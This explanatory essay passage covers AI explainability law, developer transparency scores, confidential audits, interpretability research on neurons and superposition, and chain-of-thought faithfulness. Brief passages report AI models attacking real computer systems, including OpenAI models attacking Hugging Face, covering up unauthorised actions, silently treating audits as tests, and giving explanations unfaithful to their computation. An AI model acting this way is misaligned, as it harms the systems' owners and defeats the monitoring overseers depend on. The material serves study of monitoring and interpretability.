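This defense supports Rudin's claim, since an expert could very likely follow a score with six inputs. It also suggests why the company might be so reluctant to publish. Commercial secrecy can be most valuable for the systems that would be easiest to explain, because a competitor could copy a short formula into a spreadsheet but would need expensive hardware to offer a large language model to customers, even after obtaining its weights.

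### What an explanation has to contain in EU law

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, reached a different result in another dispute about a secret score, *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman, identified only as CK, a contract costing 10 euros a month on the basis of an automated credit assessment by the company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the company to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The company went to court, claiming that a trade secret protected it from having to disclose more than it already had.

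The company had told CK little more than that it gave certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". It had also given her a score that suggested very good credit, although the actual assessment had found her unable to afford 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by a court in Vienna concluded that CK needed to know which of her data the company had used, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. To let her check the answers, the expert also wanted the company to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

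The General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people certain rights when a company makes a significant decision about them solely by automated means. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that these include a real right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company actually applied to their data. The purpose is to let people give their side and contest the decision, which requires understanding the reasons for it. The expert's list would be a good remedy for secrecy, but it isn't the explanation the court required.

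A complex formula or a detailed description of every step is therefore not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. In Burrell's terms, the court recognized that a customer may lack the expertise to understand a decision even after the company ends its secrecy. A lender that used a neural network couldn't satisfy the court by sending an applicant a file with billions of weights. The court also held that complexity does not remove the duty to explain, so the lender couldn't refuse on the grounds that the calculation was too complicated.

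The court suggested, as one possible solution, telling people to what extent different personal data would have led to a different result. A lender, for example, might tell an applicant that she would have been accepted with one missed payment instead of three. Such an explanation is easy to understand and shows the applicant what to dispute or change. It also works for very complex systems, because the lender can find it by rerunning the model with altered data, without knowing anything about how the model works internally.

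An explanation of this kind is convenient, but it can't show which procedure produced a result. It would be identical for the two switch networks, because they give the same four answers by different calculations. This may not matter to a customer who wants a phone contract, but it matters more to someone who suspects that a model is using her address as a substitute for her ethnic background, because a few altered examples could easily miss the pattern.

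The judgment also doesn't settle what a company should do if it has no intelligible procedure to describe. Since complexity is no excuse, the company would presumably have to rely on altered examples, switch to a simpler model, or give a person a real part in the decision.

The court ruled that a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see. Austrian law generally denied people access if it would compromise a trade secret. The court found this incompatible with EU law because a country can't decide the outcome of that weighing in advance.

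CK might therefore never see the whole formula, but a claim of secrecy can't stop an authority or judge from seeing it. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the justices ruled on COMPAS without knowing its weights. The two cases aren't directly comparable, because Loomis relied on his constitutional right to due process and a human judge sentenced him, whereas the EU right covers only decisions that a company bases solely on automated processing.

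### What AI developers disclose

The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a project led by researchers at Stanford, is the broadest survey of openness among companies that build large AI models. A foundation model is a large model, such as a language model, that developers can adapt to many tasks. The index's third edition, by Alexander Wan, Kevin Klyman and colleagues, appeared in December 2025 and covered 13 companies.

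The researchers check each company against 100 indicators, each worth one point. The indicators cover how the company built its main model, including the data, labor and computing power; the model's properties and risks; and how the company distributes the model and what happens once people use it. A company gets a point for disclosing the information, even if it is unflattering.

The average score was about 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. IBM got 95, far ahead of Writer at 72 and AI21 Labs at 66. The best-known developers scored much lower, with Anthropic at 46, Google at 41 and OpenAI at 35. Midjourney and xAI came last with 14 each. Companies were most secretive about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use their models and what effects this has.

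Some of the fall in the average may be because the researchers revised the indicators and added companies, such as xAI and Alibaba, that scored poorly. But the scores of several returning companies also fell sharply. Meta's went from 60 to 31 and Mistral's from 55 to 18.

Releasing a model's weights did not guarantee a good transparency score. Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba had all released the weights of major models, but they scored 31, 32 and 26, all below OpenAI.

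The index measures secrecy, not complexity, so IBM's score of 95 doesn't mean that its networks are easier to understand than other companies'. A company could score all 100 points and still not know why its model gave a particular answer. The difficulty of understanding neural networks also doesn't excuse the low scores, because a developer can disclose how much computing power it used and where it got its data without being able to explain how its model works.

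### The case for secrecy

AI companies used to disclose more about their models. OpenAI published detailed papers on its early language models, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 did not disclose the model's size, training data, hardware or training method. The report cited competition and safety as reasons. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that competition was the more important reason at the time, but he expected safety to become more important as models grew more capable.

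The competitive argument for secrecy is that companies spend a great deal on finding out which data and methods work, and would have less reason to do so if rivals could read the results for free. The argument covers outputs as well as designs. Some developers withhold most of their models' reasoning text, partly so that competitors can't use it to train their own models. But competition only explains why companies keep this information from rivals, not why regulators or courts should also be denied access.

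Gaming is a problem when people can use knowledge of a system to get around it. If an email provider published the exact weights of its spam filter, spammers would rewrite their messages to pass. The same goes for systems that detect fraud or rank search results.

The risk of gaming depends on what a system measures. A defendant who learns the weights in COMPAS can't become older or erase an arrest. He could lie about anything officials don't verify, but he can already guess which answers sound bad. Some apparent gaming of credit scores is what lenders want, because a person who learns that late payments count heavily may start paying on time. The argument for secrecy is therefore much stronger for spam filters than for COMPAS.

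Security is the most serious reason to keep the weights of a dangerous model private. Someone with the weights can train the model further to remove its safeguards, and the developer can't take back a file that people have copied. Detailed accounts of a model's weaknesses can also help attackers. But security doesn't justify secrecy about everything. A summary of the training data or a count of the people who use a model for medical advice is unlikely to help anyone build a weapon.

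These arguments are all against publication, but a company can show its system to someone without publishing it. Burrell and Pasquale both discuss trusted auditors who could examine a system in confidence. Companies already let outside accountants see their books without giving competitors access, and the EU judgment gives courts and data protection authorities a similar role. Confidential audits answer most of the case for secrecy, but each additional person with access to a model's weights could leak them. Companies can reduce that risk by having auditors work on company machines.

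Confidential audits don't give a defendant or a customer an explanation, and the public has to trust the auditor instead of the company. They also don't make a complex model simpler, so an auditor with every weight of a frontier model has the same difficulty understanding it as the people who trained it.

### What an outside auditor can see

Stephen Casper, Carson Ezell and colleagues argue in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that what an audit can find depends heavily on the auditor's access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs, while one with white-box access can also examine the weights and activations and train the model further. The paper also discusses access to material outside the model, such as the training data, the documentation and the company's own test results.

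Black-box access may not be enough, because systems that work differently can pass the same tests, as the two switch networks do. The weights of a large model are hard to interpret, but access to them allows stronger tests. For example, an auditor can use the weights to calculate which changes to a prompt are most likely to break the model's safeguards, instead of guessing.

In some cases, outside evaluators have had more than chat access to a model. When METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025, OpenAI let METR read reasoning text hidden from ordinary users and answered questions about the model's training. OpenAI also required its communications and legal staff to review and approve METR's report before publication. The company therefore controlled both what METR could see and whether it could publish its findings.

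Audits of this kind may soon become more common in the United States. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a White House accord in which they promised to monitor risks, set up internal controls and bring in outside auditors or evaluators. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reported in December that each company had agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for its technical safety controls by January 31, 2027. An independent committee of each company's board should also aim to meet by then to review compliance. The commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

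None of the dated commitments covers what the auditors may see. A company could meet the December deadline by hiring a firm that only sends prompts to a finished model, or one that can examine the weights, training records and internal test results. The EU's AI Act is more specific. It allows the European Commission to request access to a general-purpose model, including its source code, to evaluate it.

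The accord also does not define who is qualified to assess a company, what makes an assessor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest, as Desai (2026) points out in *Schellman CEO*. An auditing firm might help design a company's safety controls and then assess them favorably, or agree to leave the largest risks out of its review. Desai wants auditors to have access to enough evidence and the freedom to report unwelcome findings, and wants their reports to state what they did not examine. Desai's own company sells such assessments and would benefit from stricter rules about who may perform them, but the objection still holds. Under the accord, two companies could both announce that they had passed an outside audit even if one auditor had studied the model's weights and the other had only used the product.

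## How much of a network can be read by those who have all of it

An auditor who has every weight of a language model can look up any number in it, but still has to work out what the numbers do. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to explain a network's behavior by identifying what its internal parts compute, which is a bit like reconstructing a program's source code from its compiled version. They have made a lot of progress since 2023, and in October and November 2026 they argued in public about how much.

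Some of that argument came from running together three claims:

- People can inspect the parts of a network, meaning that they can read off any weight or activation.
- People can describe the parts, meaning that they can say in words what makes a neuron active and what it does to the output.
- People understand the behavior of the whole network, meaning that they can explain why it produced an output and say what it would do with inputs they haven't tried.

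All of these are true of the switch network. Nobody disputes that people can inspect the parts of a large open-weight model, and most of the research is about describing those parts.

### Neurons that respond to unrelated things

A natural way to study a neuron is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones that make the neuron most active. This works well for h2, the neuron in the switch network that is positive only when both switches are on. It also works for many neurons in the early layers of image networks, which respond to simple things such as curves. Neurons in deeper layers are often more puzzling. The best-known example comes from *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues. It describes a neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs.

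Some neurons appear to respond to several unrelated things, which researchers call polysemanticity. If a neuron responds to both cats and cars, a high activation could mean either one. Switching the neuron off to see how the network performs without its cat detector may also damage its car detector.

Language models looked even harder to interpret. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata recalls two results from 2023. Anthropic researchers scored the neurons of a small one-layer language model on a scale up to 14, and the median neuron got 0, meaning the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. At OpenAI, Cammarata started a project in which GPT-4 wrote explanations of the neurons in an older model, GPT-2 XL. By the project's most generous measure, about 1.7 percent of the neurons were interpretable. Both results are now dated, but they explain why much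 of the field stopped studying neurons one at a time.

### Six concepts in four neurons

The leading explanation for polysemanticity was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept a combination of neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a blog post for general readers, begins by noting that a network with 1,000 neurons could represent at most 1,000 concepts if every neuron stood for one concept.

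A small example shows how combinations get around this. Suppose a network has four neurons and has to recognize six things in pictures. It could give each thing a pair of neurons that turn on together:

| Thing in the picture | Neurons that turn on |
|---|---|
| Cat | 1 and 2 |
| Car | 1 and 3 |
| Violin | 1 and 4 |
| Bread | 2 and 3 |
| Bridge | 2 and 4 |
| Snow | 3 and 4 |

A neuron in the next layer can then detect cats by computing max(0, n1 + n2 − 1), where n1 and n2 are the activations of neurons 1 and 2. This is the same formula that detects "both" in the switch network. A cat gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1. A car turns on only one of the two neurons, so it gives 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. The other five detectors work the same way. With 1,000 neurons, there would be 499,500 pairs.

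A researcher who looked only at neuron 1 would find that it responds to cats, cars and violins, and might spend a long time looking for a connection that doesn't exist. The network could have grouped things in many other ways that work equally well.

The scheme fails when several concepts appear at once. A cat in the snow turns on all four neurons, so all six detectors output 1, and four of them are wrong. Superposition is therefore useful only if most concepts are absent most of the time, which is plausible for both pictures and text. Real networks would also have better options than pairs of neurons. In the usual version of the hypothesis, a concept is a direction, meaning a particular set of proportions across many neurons, and the directions are nearly perpendicular, so they interfere very little. A large layer has room for far more nearly perpendicular directions than it has neurons.

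Superposition and polysemanticity are easy to confuse. *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, points out that researchers observe polysemanticity, while superposition is only one possible explanation for it. For example, two neurons could represent two concepts, with one concept setting their activations to 1 and 1 and the other to 1 and −1. Both neurons would respond to both concepts, even though the network had enough neurons to give each concept its own.

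### Sparse autoencoders

If superposition is right, the concepts are in the network but don't correspond to individual neurons, so researchers need a way to separate them. The most popular tool for this has been the sparse autoencoder, a second, smaller network that researchers train on the activations of the one they want to study.

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations, turns it into a much longer list of numbers called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. Training minimizes

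(error in the rebuilt activations) + λ × (sum of the feature strengths)

where λ is a number the researchers choose. The penalty on feature strengths pushes most features to zero for any given input, which is what "sparse" means here. With the four neurons above, a good autoencoder would take in four activations and put out six features, one for each thing in the table. A researcher could then give each feature a name by looking at the inputs that activate it.

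In the 2023 Anthropic study, these features were far easier to interpret than the neurons they came from. Anthropic later found a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge in one of its Claude models. When researchers held that feature at a high value, the bridge came up in unrelated conversations with the model.

The autoencoder only approximates the network, and sometimes the activations don't determine which features are present. When all four neurons in the example are on, the picture might contain a cat and snow, a car and a bridge, or a violin and bread. Each pair rebuilds the activations perfectly with two features, so the training objective doesn't favor any of them.

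An analysis can also find convincing features where there are none. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it made a huge number of comparisons without correcting for chance. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) warn of the same problem in AI, where sparse autoencoders and several other methods can give plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

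One likely reason is that a random network's activations still depend on the text it receives. If the word "Tuesday" always produces a similar pattern, an autoencoder can pick the pattern out, and a researcher can correctly label it "Tuesday". But the label describes only the text, because the network has learned nothing.

A sensible label is therefore weak evidence by itself, though some features in a trained network may still be real. Researchers should at least check whether their method finds equally sensible labels in an untrained copy. Méloux and colleagues add that experiments which change activations can mislead too. They want researchers to test each explanation against specific alternatives and report its uncertainty, as they would with any other statistical estimate.

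*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reported in January that neurons were as sparse as the features of an autoencoder, which means roughly that an explanation in terms of neurons doesn't need more parts than one in terms of features. That removed one of the main reasons for training an autoencoder.

### A second look at the cat-and-car neuron

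Cammarata, who now works at the AI startup Goodfire, published *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* on October 15, 2026. It argues that the field misread its own classic examples, including the ones Cammarata helped make famous, and that researchers can study neurons directly without untangling them first. Cammarata describes the essay as informal and as a working hypothesis.

The essay reinterprets the cat-and-car neuron as a detector of V shapes. Leiphone's *推翻一切！Nick Cammarata 万字长文宣告，AI 不是黑箱，99% 神经元清晰可见*, a Chinese news report on the essay, lists other things that activate the neuron, including flames, the pointed faces of foxes and the jets of water from a fireboat. Round things such as balls and wheels push its activation in the opposite direction.

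The earlier mistake came partly from the method researchers used to visualize neurons. They would start from noise and adjust the pixels to produce the picture that activated a neuron most. InceptionV1's training images contained many cats and dogs, so the generated pictures tended to include whiskers and fur whether or not the neuron responded to animals. Cammarata's team made the generated pictures activate the network more as real images do, and also looked at what drove each neuron furthest in the negative direction.

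In a second famous example from *Zoom In*, a car detector seemed to spread its signal over a group of dog neurons, as superposition would predict. Cammarata now thinks those neurons detect symmetrical objects facing the camera, which appear in many photographs of both cars and dogs. No later neuron decodes a car signal from that combination of neurons.

Cammarata's general explanation is what the essay calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron starts by detecting one thing during training and then comes to detect others that grow out of it. One neuron began by detecting the letters "iy", then detected "diy", and later also responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it detected two unrelated things.

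This explanation is hard to test because a chain of reasonable steps can connect almost anything. Leiphone describes a neuron that went from yellow rapeseed flowers to other yellow and round things, then to dogs in flower fields, and finally to broccoli. If broccoli counts as related to rapeseed, it is hard to think of a neuron that would refute the hypothesis. Watching the neuron develop during training helps, because the steps then come from a record rather than someone's imagination, but researchers would still need to say in advance which steps the hypothesis rules out.

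A better test is to remove neurons. Cammarata retrained InceptionV1 with one layer cut from 480 neurons to 10. Each of the ten had a clear but broader function, whereas superposition seems to imply that each would respond to a jumble of unrelated shapes. One covered curves and rings that ten separate neurons had previously divided up by angle. This is good evidence against superposition in that layer. It is weaker evidence about networks in general, because curves at different angles are easier to merge into one sensible category than facts about tax law and medieval poetry are.

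The early researchers found almost no interpretable neurons in InceptionV1's last layer. Cammarata reports that newer design features, which engineers introduced to help deep layers learn, raised the share to between 99 and 100 percent without any change to the model's size or training data. If so, the low share was largely due to one old design. An old design might also explain a contrary result in AlexNet, an even older image network. *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability* found that explanations using AlexNet's neurons captured less of what the network did, and were harder for people to understand, than explanations using certain combinations of neurons. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on the newer designs.

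### What "90 percent" counts

Cammarata estimates in the essay, based on preliminary audits of Alibaba's open-weight language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7 percent have two related jobs, and researchers don't yet understand the remaining 2 to 4 percent.

A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative. The hidden neurons in the switch network have only one pole, because their activations never fall below zero. Neurons in Qwen3-32B have two, because their activations can also be negative. Each neuron multiplies its activation by a fixed list of numbers and adds the result to what later layers receive, so a negative activation has the opposite effect from a positive one.

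The percentage with one main job is higher when counting poles than it would be when counting neurons. If 90 percent of poles had one main job, and a neuron's two poles were independent of each other, only 81 percent of neurons would have one main job at each pole, and even these might have two jobs in all. Whether the V-shape neuron has two jobs (finding pointed things and finding round ones) or one (telling them apart) is largely a matter of taste.

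The figure also depends on how weak an activation researchers are willing to count. One neuron responds most strongly to text about the Titanic, and more weakly to stories about other voyages and to steam engines and other technology of the period. Counting the weaker activations means the neuron responds to several related topics instead of one. Cammarata says this is typical, and that lowering the threshold mostly brings in related things. Based only on strong activations in smaller samples, the essay estimates that about 97 percent of neurons are not arbitrary mixtures.

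Some errors make neurons look less coherent than they are. The tool sometimes assigned the Titanic neuron an unrelated second function because it used only the words before each activation. It therefore missed that the neuron was often active just before the word "boat".

Cammarata included a single number because early reviewers wanted one, and warns readers not to rely on it too heavily. The 2023 project and the 2026 audit covered different models and used different tools and standards for what counts as interpretable, so it would certainly be a mistake to say that interpretability rose from 1.7 to 90 percent in three years.

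### Testing written descriptions of neurons

Goodfire published a more technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), on November 10. Cammarata is a co-author. The paper studies another Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, which is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many groups of neurons, called experts, and a small component called a router picks a few of them for each token.

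They first tested how many neurons matter at once. For each token, they kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in a layer's chosen experts and set the other 92.2 percent to zero. The model's loss, a measure of how far off its predictions are, rose by 2.9 percent. This means that most neurons contribute little to any one prediction. It doesn't mean that 92.2 percent of them could be deleted for good, because the selection changes with every token. A small average rise could also hide serious damage to a rare but important ability.

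AI agents then ran experiments on individual neurons and wrote short descriptions of them, which the researchers tested in three ways.

The 95 percent figure is how often a separate model, given a description of a neuron, correctly judged whether a passage would activate the neuron or was just random text. That is a real success, but the test is fairly easy. A reader who knows that a neuron responds to Colorado can tell a paragraph about Denver from a random paragraph about plumbing. Telling the Denver paragraph from one about Utah would be harder. Tigges and colleagues describe a Colorado neuron that also has a rare second role involving tornadoes, and a description that left out the tornadoes would probably do well on most passages.

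The 73 percent result measures how well a neuron's description can stand in for the neuron. Switching a neuron off makes the model's predictions slightly worse. The researchers had a model use the description to guess the neuron's activation at each token, then replaced the real activations with the guesses. This repaired 73 percent of the maximum damage the method could repair. The test is more demanding because the description must convey how strongly the neuron responds as well as what it responds to. But it covers only the range where the neuron is highly active, and it measures the damage from losing one neuron. If thousands were replaced at once, the errors could accumulate or partly cancel.

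In the remaining test, the agents used the descriptions to write new text, which activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. This result is probably the best sign that the descriptions do more than summarize old examples.

All of these results are strongest for extreme activations. Tigges and colleagues find that a neuron has most of its influence through the highest 3 percent and lowest 3 percent of its activations, where descriptions are also most accurate. The paper makes a weaker claim than the essay's title does. It concludes that a neuron's important activations have a small number of functions, not that every neuron means one thing, and it accepts that some neurons are truly polysemantic.

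### What the critics dispute

Reactions to the essay ranged from calling it a major moment in scientific history to dismissing it. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarizing MIT Technology Review's report on the dispute, gives the views of three critics. Chris Potts of Stanford said that the essay was little more than a hunch and made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, put the share of top models' inner workings that researchers understand at under 0.01 percent, and thought the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind called the work interesting but said it did not significantly change the overall picture. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) also reports Nanda's objection that the claim uses the word "readable" too broadly.

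Potts's complaint was fairer in October than it is now, since the November paper tested some of the essay's claims. Hilton's 0.01 percent and Cammarata's 90 percent could easily both be right, because they describe different things. Cammarata counts neurons whose function a person can name, while Hilton is talking about how much of the computation people understand. It isn't obvious what 0.01 percent of a model's inner workings would be, so Hilton's figure is best read as an expert's way of saying "almost none".

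Cammarata conceded to MIT Technology Review that some people had taken the claims too far, that they are not a full solution, and that it remains an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

Researchers also disagree about where superposition might occur. A language model keeps a running list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects something like superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons, partly because compressing information everywhere would produce too much interference and partly because the residual stream needs compression much more. If this is right, Cammarata could be correct about neurons, but researchers would still need other tools for the information that passes between them. Descriptions of neurons also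 don't cover attention, the part of a language model that moves information from one token to another.

### Bigger models need more neurons

The 92.2 percent figure comes from a single model. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) reports a similar test on 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. This test fixed the allowed rise in loss at 2.9 percent, instead of fixing the number of neurons, and measured how many neurons each model needed for a token.

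In all four families of models without separate experts, larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons. Google's smallest Gemma 3 model needed 37.9 percent, and the largest needed 21.5 percent. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so it needed about twenty times as many.

| Model family | Range of sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
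| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

For someone who wants to explain an output, the number of neurons matters more than the share. A person who spent one second on each of the 286,000 neurons would need more than three days for a single token. Agents like Goodfire's can already write descriptions in bulk, so the rise in numbers is a serious problem for human readers but a smaller one for automated research, as long as someone can check what the agents write.

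inneratom-ai also found that the original result depended on what it left out. Besides the experts that the router picks, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B has a shared expert that is always on, and Tigges and colleagues did not touch it. Once those neurons count too, the model keeps about 18 percent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, not 7.8 percent. If all the neurons compete for places together, 12 percent are enough. These are still small shares, so the finding survives, but in a weaker form.

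In mixture-of-experts models, a neuron may look selective partly because the router can send similar tokens to the same expert, so the neuron receives only a narrow range of input. In two such models, inneratom-ai sorted the tokens with an ordinary clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. The sorting therefore seems to account for much of the selectivity in those models. But inneratom-ai has not run this check on Goodfire's model, where a token's identity has much less effect on which expert receives it.

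None of this tests whether 90 percent of poles have one main function, because counting how many neurons a model needs doesn't show what those neurons mean. inneratom-ai plans to study that claim separately.

### Using neurons to find problems

A more practical question for anyone monitoring a model is whether descriptions of neurons help to catch or change unwanted behavior. Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap studied this through a fellowship program at Anthropic. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) starts with what a neuron adds to the output as well as what activates it.

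One neuron in the open-weight model Llama 3.1 8B is active for text about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and for text about the fourth Gospel, which tradition attributes to John. In both cases it makes the word "John" more likely. Judged only by the text that activates it, the neuron looks like a textbook case of polysemanticity, and an automated description of what activates it didn't mention John.

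In the cases that Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 percent of the time or less. They also found that it usually takes changes to many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Those neurons generally represent concepts related to the fact, so people can still read the fact even though it is spread across them.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labeled examples. Neurons worked about as well as trained methods for steering a model, which means changing its behavior by adding to its activations. These results are useful because neurons need no extra training or labels, and a developer may not have labels for a new kind of problem.

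Neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviors that researchers had deliberately trained into models. They helped expose a weakness in "unlearning", further training meant to make a model forget dangerous knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods that Shone and Dunlap tested on cybersecurity knowledge appeared to hide that knowledge rather than remove it. A test that only asked the model questions could easily miss this, because a model that won't give an answer can look the same from outside as one that no longer contains it.

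These experiments used open-weight models and behaviors that somebody already knew to look for. Problems that nobody has thought of are harder to find, and they worry people most.

### From described parts to a whole

Strong evidence supports the claim that people who have a network's weights can inspect every part of it. There is good but incomplete evidence that they can describe most neurons in the models tested, at least when the neurons are strongly active. The evidence does not support the claim that anyone understands the whole behavior of a large language model.

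To know what a network does, a person has to know how its parts combine as well as what each part does. In the switch network, one hidden neuron counts the switches that are on, and the other, h2, detects when both are on. These descriptions are complete and correct, but they would remain so if the output weight on h2 were 1 instead of −2, and the network would then output 3 instead of 0 when both switches are on. Working out how two hidden neurons combine takes a moment, but when hundreds of thousands are active at each token and each reply contains many tokens, people can do it only for selected pieces of behavior.

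Explanations of a network may also fail on unfamiliar inputs. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory should be judged by how well it predicts new situations, not by how well it explains known ones, and asks what texts Goodfire used. The post suggests trying gibberish, strange tokens that make models misbehave, attempts to get around a model's safeguards, and puzzles with a made-up pattern that the model has to learn from the prompt. It also proposes that an explanation should help people predict what the model will do better than they could by reading the prompt alone. Describing a neuron as "Colorado" adds little if the prompt is about Colorado.

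Some researchers try to interpret a network's activations without a complete account of its parts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a language model to turn a list of activations into a written description, and another copy to rebuild the activations from the description alone. If the rebuilt list is close to the original, the description must contain much of the information in the activations. Anthropic used this method when it audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release, and found cases where the model represented the situation as a test without stating this in its output.

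The training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than truthfulness, so a description could in principle be misleading and still allow accurate reconstruction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their audit findings with other methods. An investigator can use a tool like this to find leads without explaining every neuron involved.

Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team's main aim used to be to fully understand how neural networks work, by breaking them into parts and describing how the parts interact. Over the past year it has shifted towards work that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as monitoring activations for signs of misbehavior and finding out why a model did something it shouldn't have. The shift is partly due to urgency, as Claude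 and other AI systems have already attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators need to know what caused a particular incident, which they can sometimes learn without understanding the rest of the model.

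## Written reasoning as a view of the process

Investigators looking for the cause of an incident often start with the text a model wrote as it worked, which is much easier to read than its activations. In July 2026, several OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face on their own. In *Why are AI safety experts alarmed by reports OpenAI's Astra model uses "recurrent depth"?* (Kahn, 2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a Washington think tank, said that reading the models' chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

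A model that writes out its reasoning is less of a black box than one that gives only an answer. But the chain of thought is itself an output, not a record of the activations. Researchers call a chain of thought faithful to the extent that it reflects what produced the answer, and it can be clear, sensible and even correct without being faithful.

### Text that does part of the work

In the birdseed problem, a model may need to write down the 90 days before it can give the answer, 90 cups. A model runs through its layers once per token, which limits how much it can compute before it has to write something. Once it has written 90, it can use that intermediate result when computing later tokens. It is also possible that the activations already contain the answer and the model doesn't need the written number to reach it.

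One way to test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning is to edit the text. Suppose a researcher changes 90 to 80 and lets the model continue. If it now answers 80 cups, the answer depended on the written number. If it still answers 90, the number came from somewhere else. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes similar experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut Claude models' reasoning short, reworded it and inserted mistakes. The answers depended on the text much more in some tasks than in others.

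A model's written reasoning occasionally contains an error that doesn't affect its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) gives the example of a model that calculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16 when it should be 13, then uses 13 to calculate the perimeter without mentioning the change. If the other sides are 5 and 12, the written working leads to a perimeter of 33, but the model corrects the error in its activations and gets the right answer, 30.

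At other times, a model keeps generating reasoning long after it has settled on an answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites research by Boppana and colleagues, who call such reasoning "performative." This is more likely on easy problems. According to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026), answers depend more on the written steps when a problem requires more computation and when developers have trained the model specifically for reasoning.

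A model can also need to write tokens to reach its answer even when the words don't reflect what it computes while writing them, as Davies and Bearman (2026) describe in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*. In an extreme case, Pfau and colleagues (2024) trained small models to solve problems with the help of a row of dots. The dots gave the models room for more computation but gave a reader no information about it. Cutting the text short can therefore show that an answer depends on it, but not that the words mean what they appear to mean.

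### How a model adds 36 and 59

A well-known comparison between a model's explanation and its activations comes from Anthropic's 2025 study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Researchers asked the model for 36 + 59 in one word, and it answered 95. They found that it had run two calculations in parallel. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other used only the last digits, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 always ends in 5. Later layers combined the two results. A rough estimate is enough because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5, and the one closest to 92 is 95.

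The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its reply was that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. Schools teach this method, but the researchers had found the model using a different one. According to Anthropic, the model probably learned to explain arithmetic separately from learning to do it. It learned to explain arithmetic from explanations that people had written, but it had to learn to do sums in its activations without such a guide, and training favored whatever method gave the right digits.

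The model wrote this explanation after it had answered, so the text couldn't have contributed to the answer. If it had written out the carrying first, the written 15 might well have been part of the calculation, so the example doesn't show that chains of thought are fiction.

The analysis of the activations has limits too. Anthropic says that its method captures only a fraction of the computation, even for short prompts, and that people need a few hours to understand the results for a prompt of a few dozen words. But the researchers did test the last-digit part, using a different prompt in which the model had to complete a year. When they replaced the features for "6 plus 9" with features for "9 plus 9", the model's answer changed from 1995 to 1998.

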